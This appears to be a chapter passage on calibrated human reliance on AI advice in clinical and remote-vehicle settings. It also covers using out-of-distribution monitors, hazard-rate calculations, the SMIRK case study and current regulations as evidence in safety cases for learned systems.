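A doctor who gets advice from a model usually has more time than a driver, but has to decide whether to believe the advice. The doctor can over-rely on the model by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice and giving a worse answer. A measure that reduces one of these errors often increases the other. For example, telling doctors that a model is excellent may persuade them to accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

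Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) relied on a model too little. They answered each question, then saw the model's answer, and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the model had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%, so on typical questions they would have done much better by copying the model. The explanations made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8% afterward.

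People who were more certain of their first answer were less willing to change it. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. Their low accuracy suggests that their confidence was often poorly calibrated, which makes this reluctance harder to justify. Judging by its test statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants.

Doctors can rely too much or too little on a model's result. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* notes that seeing the result can bias radiologists without their noticing, while senior radiologists may favour their own judgement. Asking for the doctor's opinion first reduces the model's initial influence, but it takes more time and may make the doctor reluctant to change a wrong answer.

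### Showing the model's confidence

If people trust a model too much on hard cases and too little on easy ones, showing its confidence might help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this with 72 online workers in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). The workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker did 40 more, eight from each of five levels of model confidence. They gave their own answer and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. They earned a small bonus for correct answers.

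Some workers saw a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. Workers who saw the figures switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was low. Workers who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. The display helped people judge when to trust the model, even in versions where they had to choose before seeing its answer.

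But it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the workers were less accurate at every level of model confidence. The cases the model was unsure about were usually hard for people too.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose half of the cases are easy for a model and half are hard, and people follow the model only on the easy ones:

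| | Model | Person without special knowledge | Person with special knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Hard cases | 55% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the combination | – | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The model alone gets 75%. The same sensible use of confidence therefore lowers accuracy with the first person and raises it with the second. A hospital that wants to know whether a confidence display will help has to measure where its doctors do better than the model, which the model's overall accuracy doesn't show.

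To give some workers knowledge the model lacked, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy hid marital status from the model and told those workers they had done so. This didn't significantly change how often the workers switched, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without it. The team also replaced the confidence figure with a chart of how each fact had affected the prediction. The chart didn't help workers judge when to trust the model, but only nine people tested it. The main experiment also had only nine people per version, so it could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

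A warning that an input is unfamiliar means that the confidence figure may not apply. The answer may still be right, as the runway detector's often was on slightly noisy images, so a person who discards every flagged answer can lose many good ones.

The warning is more useful if it also includes what is unusual about the input. A radiologist who reads "This X-ray may be from a child, and the model was trained on adults" has a reason to use knowledge that the model lacks, while one who reads only "Unfamiliar input" has to guess what is wrong. Many detectors can't supply a reason because they measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a large distance has no simple meaning. In that case, the system could withhold the model's answer until the doctor has recorded an opinion. This would reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.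 *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for doctors and AI to work together, discusses anchoring as a problem for such systems.

Hospitals should test these warnings on cases where the model is right as well as on its errors. If they tested only on errors, a warning that made doctors distrust every output would appear to work.

### When most alarms are false

People who receive mostly false alarms can learn to ignore them, which is known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. If fewer than 2% of alarms are real, as in the video example in the previous section, someone who ignores an alarm is right more than 98% of the time. Each decision to ignore one seems reasonable, but together these decisions can make the monitor useless.

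Alarms also take attention away from other work, so in emergency medicine a false alarm about one patient can harm another. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, break up doctors' work, encourage workarounds, and lead to clinical errors.

A monitor that catches fewer errors can be safer if people act on more of its alerts. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of a model's errors but raises so many false alarms that doctors act on only half of its alerts. They then correct at most 47.5% of the errors. A second monitor catches 80% of the errors with few false alarms, and doctors act on 90% of its alerts, so they correct at most 72%. A test of the monitors alone would favour the first, so a hospital should also measure how doctors respond to alerts before it chooses a threshold.

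A hospital can also match how an alert is delivered to how urgent it is. A wrong drug dose may justify interrupting a doctor, while a scan with doubtful brightness can wait in a list for later review. Requiring a click on every alert isn't a good solution, because people soon click out of habit, and a record of clicks doesn't show that anyone read the message.

### Learning to defer

Instead of showing every doubtful answer to a doctor, a system can decide who handles each case. Selective prediction, described earlier, passes a case on when the model's confidence is low. Learning to defer also considers whether the clinician is likely to do better. The system passes the case to the clinician if

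P(clinician right) − P(model right) > c,

where c represents the cost of the clinician's time. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans and c = 0.05:

| Model's score for disease | Scans | Model right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 98% | 96% | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 200 | 65% | 85% | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 93% | 90% | Model |

The model alone gets 90.9% right and the clinician alone 93.2%. Together they get 94.9%, and the clinician reads only 200 scans.

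CoDoC, which researchers at Google and their partners published in 2023, learns such a rule from past cases. It needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis for each case, but not the images. The researchers tested it on past breast scans from a UK screening programme, where two people normally read each scan and further review settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, with the same rate of missed cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial models, again without missing more cases.

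Other studies suggest that doctors and models have different strengths. In the liver CT study above, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring. A rule for combining them reduced the need for a radiologist by between 73.7% and 92.0%. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a model classified more than half of the possible pneumonia cases, and a group of radiologists classified those where its confidence was low. The combination was more accurate than either alone. The online workers in the income experiment had no such advantage on the hard cases.

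CoDoC's rule assumes that clinicians will keep making the same pattern of errors as in past cases. But deferral changes their work from reading a mixture of easy and hard scans to reading mostly hard ones. They may do better because they have more time for each scan, or worse because they get tired or lose practice at recognising ordinary scans. They may also become more willing to report disease if they know that the model's confidence was low. If the clinician in the example drops from 85% to 60% on the deferred scans, the clinician and model together get only 89.9% right, which is worse than the model alone.

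A switch to a new scanner can also change the model's errors. The model might give a sick patient a low disease score, and the deferral rule would then not send the scan to the clinician. An OOD monitor therefore has to check each scan before the deferral rule runs.

To detect both problems, a hospital can send clinicians a random sample of the scans that the model would normally decide. If the model decides 800 scans a week, a 2% sample adds 16 to their work. After a year, the hospital has about 830 sampled scans and can estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. This sampling is too slow to catch a sudden fault. The hospital also needs a separate check on the deferred scans, such as having a second clinician read some of them.

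A safer but less efficient arrangement keeps a person involved in every case. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this with photographs of the back of the eye. The model and one person read each image independently, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This required much less human work than using two human readers, and accuracy was similar in some of the settings tested. If 10% of images go to arbitration, 100 images need about 110 human readings instead of 210.

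### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

When a system refuses to answer, someone has to be available to deal with the case. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They were studying the use of a Google model that looked for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

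Before the model was introduced, a nurse photographed and assessed each patient's eyes, then sent the images to an ophthalmologist for review. The nurses' ability to assess the images varied. The model was meant to give an immediate result, but it rejected poor-quality images. This was a sensible precaution, since a blurred picture may hide signs of disease.

The developers had made the model cautious, and in the clinics it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable. Many clinics couldn't make the room dark enough for good photographs. The protocol required nurses to refer patients with ungradable images to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Those patients faced a journey and time off work.

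Rejections like these can account for most referrals. Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients need a specialist and 20% get an ungradable result, regardless of their health. The system refers 200 people because their images are ungradable. If it makes no mistakes on the other 800, it refers 40 of them for disease. Of the 240 people referred, 190 don't need a specialist.

The nurse could take another photograph, improve the lighting or use eye drops to widen the pupils, but each takes time at a busy clinic. It may be better to send the image to the specialist before sending the patient. Google reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that it made this change after the fieldwork. Specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records, then decided whether a visit was necessary.

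*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The model gave immediate results, and a retina specialist also checked every image as a precaution. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many patients were referred only because of an ungradable image. The programme ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and may have partly overlapped with the work of Beede and colleagues.

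Checking every image protects patients from mistakes the model makes with high confidence, but it saves specialists little time. Checking them all also doesn't show whether patients benefit from getting their results sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the programme, suggests that patients may be more likely to keep a specialist appointment if they learn the result at the clinic, but treats this as an open question.

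### Helping vehicles from a distance

Remote operators may have to understand an unfamiliar traffic scene quickly, as drivers do, and they often judge a system's proposal without knowing how the system reached it, as doctors do. They also serve many vehicles and start each request without having followed the journey.

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control and requests information or permission. It might propose a path around a parked lorry, and the operator approves, rejects or replaces the path. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a network. At 10 m/s, a total delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3 m to the distance the vehicle travels while the operator reacts to a new hazard. Remote driving is therefore much more sensitive to a poor connection than remote assistance.

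Neither is a good response to an immediate danger. A vehicle at 15 m/s travels 180 m in the 12 seconds an operator might need to understand the scene. It has to slow down or reach a safe place by itself before it asks for help, and it needs a default action if nobody answers. A stopped vehicle may still block an ambulance, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut, so the operator's time is limited even after the vehicle stops.

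The request should show the operator what the vehicle detects, what it proposes and where its confidence is low. A live picture alone may not reveal that the vehicle has missed a police officer's signal. But a proposal with only an "approve" button encourages over-reliance. If an operator handles one proposal a minute and one in 200 is wrong, a wrong one appears on average only every three hours and 20 minutes. The company can insert simulated requests with known errors and count how many the operator catches, as long as no real vehicle depends on the answer.

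Regulators can require a company to plan this work in advance. Draft EU rules (European Commission, 2021) listed manoeuvres that need a control centre's approval, along with limits on fog and rainfall, among the operating conditions to describe. The availability of remote staff then becomes one of a vehicle's operating conditions. If vehicles need approval at certain crossings and the control centre loses its connection, the company has to keep them away from those crossings.

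Responsibility also has to lie with someone who can fix the system. Under UK proposals, a "no-user-in-charge operator" is responsible for vehicles that have no person in charge on board. The operator, typically an organisation, responds to alerts, maintains and insures the vehicles, and oversees their safe operation. If an employee misses a request because 30 others arrived at once, the organisation, not the employee, can hire more staff or reduce the number of vehicles on the road.

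## Monitoring as evidence in a safety case

Before putting a learned system into service, a company usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument is organized as a tree, in which a broad claim at the top rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest claims rest on evidence such as test reports.

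Suppose a company claims that its driverless shuttle avoids pedestrians within its operational design domain (ODD), which requires daylight. Tests in daylight can support that claim, but they don't cover dusk. As Hodge and colleagues point out, nobody can assume that a safety guarantee still holds once the system has left its ODD. The company must therefore also claim that the shuttle stays acceptably safe when the light fails. A monitor's test results can help show that the shuttle detects the falling light in time, but the company needs other evidence that the shuttle then does something safe and that this response works at dusk.

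*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for building a safety case around a learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to deploying it, and each has a template for its part of the argument. At deployment, the developer must monitor the key assumptions about the environment and reduce the risk if one fails. In one example, a car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

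The developer also keeps an "erroneous behaviour log" of the wrong inputs and outputs to expect, and argues that the system will detect the dangerous ones and respond acceptably. The AMLAS template includes the claim that the system's behaviour in service continues to meet its safety requirements, but AMLAS refers readers elsewhere for how to support that claim.

### From ODD exits to a hazard rate

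A safety case often needs a number for how frequently things will go wrong. Here is an invented calculation for the shuttle over 100,000 hours of driving:

| Event | Assumed frequency | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle leaves its ODD | Once in 100 hours | 1,000 |
| The model makes a dangerous error | 20% of exits | 200 |
| The monitor misses the exit | 5% of those errors | 10 |
| The monitor catches it but the fallback fails | 2% of the other 190 | 3.8 |

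The last two rows add up to about 14 hazards, or one every 7,200 hours. In general,

hazard rate = λ × e × (m + (1 − m) × f),

where λ is the number of exits per hour, e the chance of a dangerous model error during an exit, m the chance that the monitor misses the exit given that error, and f the chance that the fallback fails. It is tempting to multiply all four figures together, which would give only 0.2 hazards. That would be wrong, because a fallback can't help if the monitor never triggers it.

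Under the same formula, halving the number of exits helps most, reducing the total from 14 to 7. Halving the miss rate reduces it to 9, and halving the fallback's failure rate reduces it only to 12. Ending service an hour before sunset might be one way to halve the number of exits.

The calculation leaves out the model's errors inside the ODD, which need a separate estimate, and the hazards caused by unnecessary fallbacks. If the shuttle stops needlessly once every 10 hours and one such stop in 1,000 creates a hazard, that adds 10 hazards in 100,000 hours, nearly as many as the monitor and fallback fail to prevent.

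### When the model and the monitor fail together

The miss rate m applies to exits in which the model makes a dangerous error. Developers may instead measure how often the monitor misses any exit, which is easier. The two rates are equal only if the monitor is no more likely to miss an exit when the model is wrong. Suppose there are really two kinds of exit:

| Kind of exit | Exits | Model wrong | Monitor misses | Both |
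|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly dim light | 800 | 5% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Low sun in the camera | 200 | 80% | 21% | 33.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 34 |

The overall rates are still 20% and 5%, but the model and monitor now fail together 34 times instead of 10. The monitor misses 17% of the exits in which the model is wrong. Including fallback failures, the number of hazards rises from 14 to 37.

A monitor can easily fail at the same time as the model when both use the same camera, training images or internal features. The runway detector's box monitor had this problem in noisy images because it had nothing to check when the detector missed the runway. A light sensor on the shuttle's roof would depend less on what the camera receives.

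Combining several outputs from one model has the same weakness. In another AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car follows the majority result over a series of frames. If errors were independent, the majority over five frames would be right 94% of the time. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent, so the majority's accuracy could stay close to 80%.

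### Evidence for the monitor itself

A monitor that supports a safety claim needs its own testable requirements, such as limits on its response time, missed model failures and false alarms. The shuttle's monitor might have to reject the model's output within half a second of the light falling below a stated level, in at least 95% of the cases where the model would miss a pedestrian, and cause no more than one needless stop every ten hours.

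The test data must be independent of the data used to set the threshold, and preferably collected by different people. They should also represent the conditions of use, which is hard to demonstrate. A research project for the European aviation regulator tried methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. Its report, the MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), found that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need careful analysis by experts, although they help to structure an assessment. A developer therefore can't show that a dataset is complete and representative just by quoting a score from one of these methods.

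Timing evidence should cover the slowest cases, measured on the hardware the vehicle will carry with its other software running. An average of 20 milliseconds is not enough if processing a crowded street scene occasionally takes a full second, since a fast response matters most there.

The developer also has to work out what happens when the monitor or its inputs fail. For example, a frozen camera may keep sending the same ordinary picture. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector will accept it every time, so the system needs a separate check that new pictures are arriving.

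A broken monitor can also go unnoticed, because it looks like a working monitor with nothing to report. Suppose a monitor breaks without warning about once in 10,000 hours. If the shuttle tests it every 100 hours with a picture it should reject, the monitor will be broken about 0.5% of the time. If a mechanic tests it only every 2,000 hours, that rises to about 9%, which is more than the miss rate in the first calculation.

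### No misses in n trials

If a monitor catches every one of 300 test cases, its true miss rate may still be above zero. With a miss rate of p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no misses, the bound is 1%. Supporting the shuttle's 5% miss rate takes about 60 trials without a miss, and a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

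Each of these trials has to be a separate exit in which the model makes a dangerous error. Three thousand frames from one drive at dusk are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The shuttle's model makes such an error once every 500 hours, so collecting 60 of them takes 30,000 hours of driving, and collecting 3,000 takes 1.5 million. The company can get results sooner by driving at dusk on purpose, but then the bound applies to those staged drives, which may be easier for the monitor than real exits.

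The bound holds only for the population from which the trials came. If the company tests fog, dusk and low sun, the bound covers that mixture of conditions but not conditions that nobody foresaw. A miss rate for a group of inputs depends on how often each kind occurs, and nobody can list the unforeseen conditions or draw a random sample from them. Their miss rate is therefore undefined, however many tests the company runs in fog.

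Records of ordinary driving can support a weaker claim, about how often new kinds of exit appear. If the company records 1,000 exits and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind, the standard Good–Turing estimate is that about 12 in 1,000 future exits will be of a kind not yet seen. This assumes that conditions stay the same and that people can agree on what counts as a new kind. The company could then assume the worst, that the model is wrong and the monitor misses the problem in every exit of an unseen kind. That would add 12 hazards per 100,000 hours to the original 14.

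### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and provides the whole safety case with its code and data. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, and the team warns against using it in a real car. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daytime weather, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case required all 34 of the documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

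A radar first looks for any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLO detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks the part of the image around the detection and rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is too high. Finally, a set of rules checks for impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes every check.

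The OOD detector can therefore prevent braking but never cause it. Its purpose is to stop "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a person. The team considered this especially hard to control because the driver can't counteract it, whereas an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. Because the driver can still brake, the fallback after an alarm is to leave the driving to them. A driverless shuttle could not use that fallback, so the same test results would support a much weaker safety case for it.

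Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. Detections that overlapped too little with the true outline counted as false. The results for the main requirements were:

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
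| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model met the limit on false detections only with the OOD detector, which also made missed pedestrians about 18 times as common. Within 80 m, the detector rejected 2,762 correct detections and removed 307 false ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one. The ratio would differ on a real road, since 97% of the test images showed pedestrians. Some of the false detections were children whose outlines the model had drawn badly, and braking for them would have been right.

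The last row has two limits because the paper's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while its table of test results allows 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but with the OOD detector it meets this one only under the 3% limit.

In the published counts, all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 m, and 2,546 of them (92%) were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The autoencoder had learned from images of a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes, so it may well have been right to treat the worker as unfamiliar. But road workers are explicitly part of SMIRK's ODD, so for the safety case each rejection of the worker is a missed pedestrian. The overall 3.2% is comfortably within the 7% limit, but it does not show that most of the extra misses were of a road worker.

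SMIRK also follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If it rejects an object in one frame, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, however ordinary it looks later. One false alarm can therefore cancel the braking, and a per-image miss rate doesn't show how often this would happen.

The team then tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios and repeated each with small random changes. In the 25 basic scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity, but it still hit two pedestrians because they started too close. It never braked for the cubes, cones, pyramids and spheres in the other 13 scenarios or their repeats, which makes 26 trials without ghost braking. Even if these were independent random trials, the upper bound on the rate of ghost braking would be about 11%, and the repeats were too similar to the originals to count as independent.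 More importantly, we can infer very little about deer or traffic cones in the real world from a bound for four geometric shapes.

The timing evidence was stronger. SMIRK has 100 milliseconds to process each image, and the slowest result in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds. The researchers also acknowledged that the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at short range, and they switched it off for objects closer than 10 m.

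Their case has a gap in the monitoring of environmental assumptions, which AMLAS calls for. An early version of the autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it couldn't pick out the geometric shapes, so the team changed it to examine only the area around each detected object. No component in the final design checks directly for daylight or clear weather, so the argument about ghost braking is much better developed than the one about leaving the ODD.

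### What regulators and standards ask for

None of the main standards and rules for learned systems sets a maximum miss rate for an OOD monitor. They differ mostly in whether they call for a monitor and in what the developer must do with its results.

EASA's *Concept Paper*, the aviation guidance described earlier, is the most specific. It calls for a system to check that the range and distribution of its inputs are within the ODD, to check its outputs and confidence, and to record the results. If an input is outside even the operational domain of the whole system, the task can't continue, and the system needs alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe.

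The hazard-rate calculation departs from normal aviation practice, in which engineers calculate failure rates only for hardware and control software errors through rigorous development. Where a safety assessment needs a failure rate for a learned component, EASA wants test results to provide a cautious estimate for each type of failure, but it acknowledges that linking test results to failure rates is difficult. For now, it will not accept learned components at the highest assurance levels, such as A and B for airborne systems, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

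EASA's proposed rules, mentioned earlier, are in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. An industry committee is writing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and certify aviation products that contain machine learning.

Two voluntary vehicle standards call for a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers the argument, the data and the measures during operation. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, lists topics that the safety case must address. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. For the shuttle, one indicator might be the number of ODD exits per 100 hours.

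For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration concentrates on changes after approval. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance in use. Separate final guidance from December 2024 covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies the kinds of change it intends to make and the tests each must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

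The EU AI Act applies most widely and gives the least technical detail. Article 13 requires instructions that state a high-risk system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which is close to requiring a written ODD. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, notice anomalies and stop it. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A developer could use a monitor to help meet all three, but the articles don't explicitly require an OOD detector. For aircraft and cars, the Act works through each industry's own rules instead of applying these articles directly. NPA 2025-07 is aviation's response.

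The European Union has also postponed these duties. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, opened for consultation in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Still in preparation when EASA's paper appeared in March 2024 |
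| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary, first published 2020, third edition 2023 |
| FDA guidance on monitoring and lifecycle | Draft, January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Law; duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### Revising the case after deployment

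A safety case rests on predictions that can be checked against service records. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to maintain the case for as long as the system operates and to log any violation of its requirements, because a violation can invalidate the case. EASA distinguishes three uses for such records. The operator uses them to manage day-to-day safety, the developer uses them to look for drift away from the assumed ODD, and investigators use them after an accident.

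Suppose the shuttle company expected one ODD exit per 100 hours and logs 30 in its first 1,000 hours. That is three times the expected number, far too many to attribute to chance, and the estimated hazards rise from 14 to about 41 per 100,000 hours. The company has to reduce the exits, improve the monitor or the fallback, or admit that the safety case no longer supports running the service.

Misses are harder to count because the monitor's own log doesn't contain them. The company needs a second source, such as weather records. If these show 50 exits and the monitor detected 45 of them, it missed 10%, twice the assumed rate. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would still miss at least five out of 50 about one time in ten. But a single confirmed miss can matter when there is little other evidence. If the company relied on 60 trials without a miss and the monitor misses the next one, the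 upper bound on the miss rate rises from 5% to almost 8%.

It also matters which claim an incident contradicts. Waymo's flood incident in San Antonio contradicted a claim about the car's response, so better evidence about detecting water would not have repaired the argument.

Operators should be able to narrow the ODD without waiting for new tests, since every hour of delay exposes people to a known problem. But if the shuttle company lowers its rainfall limit during a storm, its whole fleet may pull over at the same time. It would often be safer to stop new trips and let the current ones finish.

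To widen the ODD, the developer needs new evidence and, where the ODD is a legal limit, the regulator's permission, as Waymo did in California. The developer has to test the model, the monitor and the fallback in the added conditions, then retest them in the old ones. For example, if the company retrains its OOD detector on night images so that the shuttle can run after dark, the detector may stop rejecting the nearly black image from a covered lens in daytime.

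A company can also widen the ODD in practice without changing the written limits. If staff tire of needless stops and raise the monitor's threshold, the shuttle will keep driving in conditions that used to stop it. A change to the threshold therefore needs the same review as a change to the written limits. The system shouldn't change the threshold itself, because a long run without accidents outside the ODD may only mean that nobody stepped into the road.
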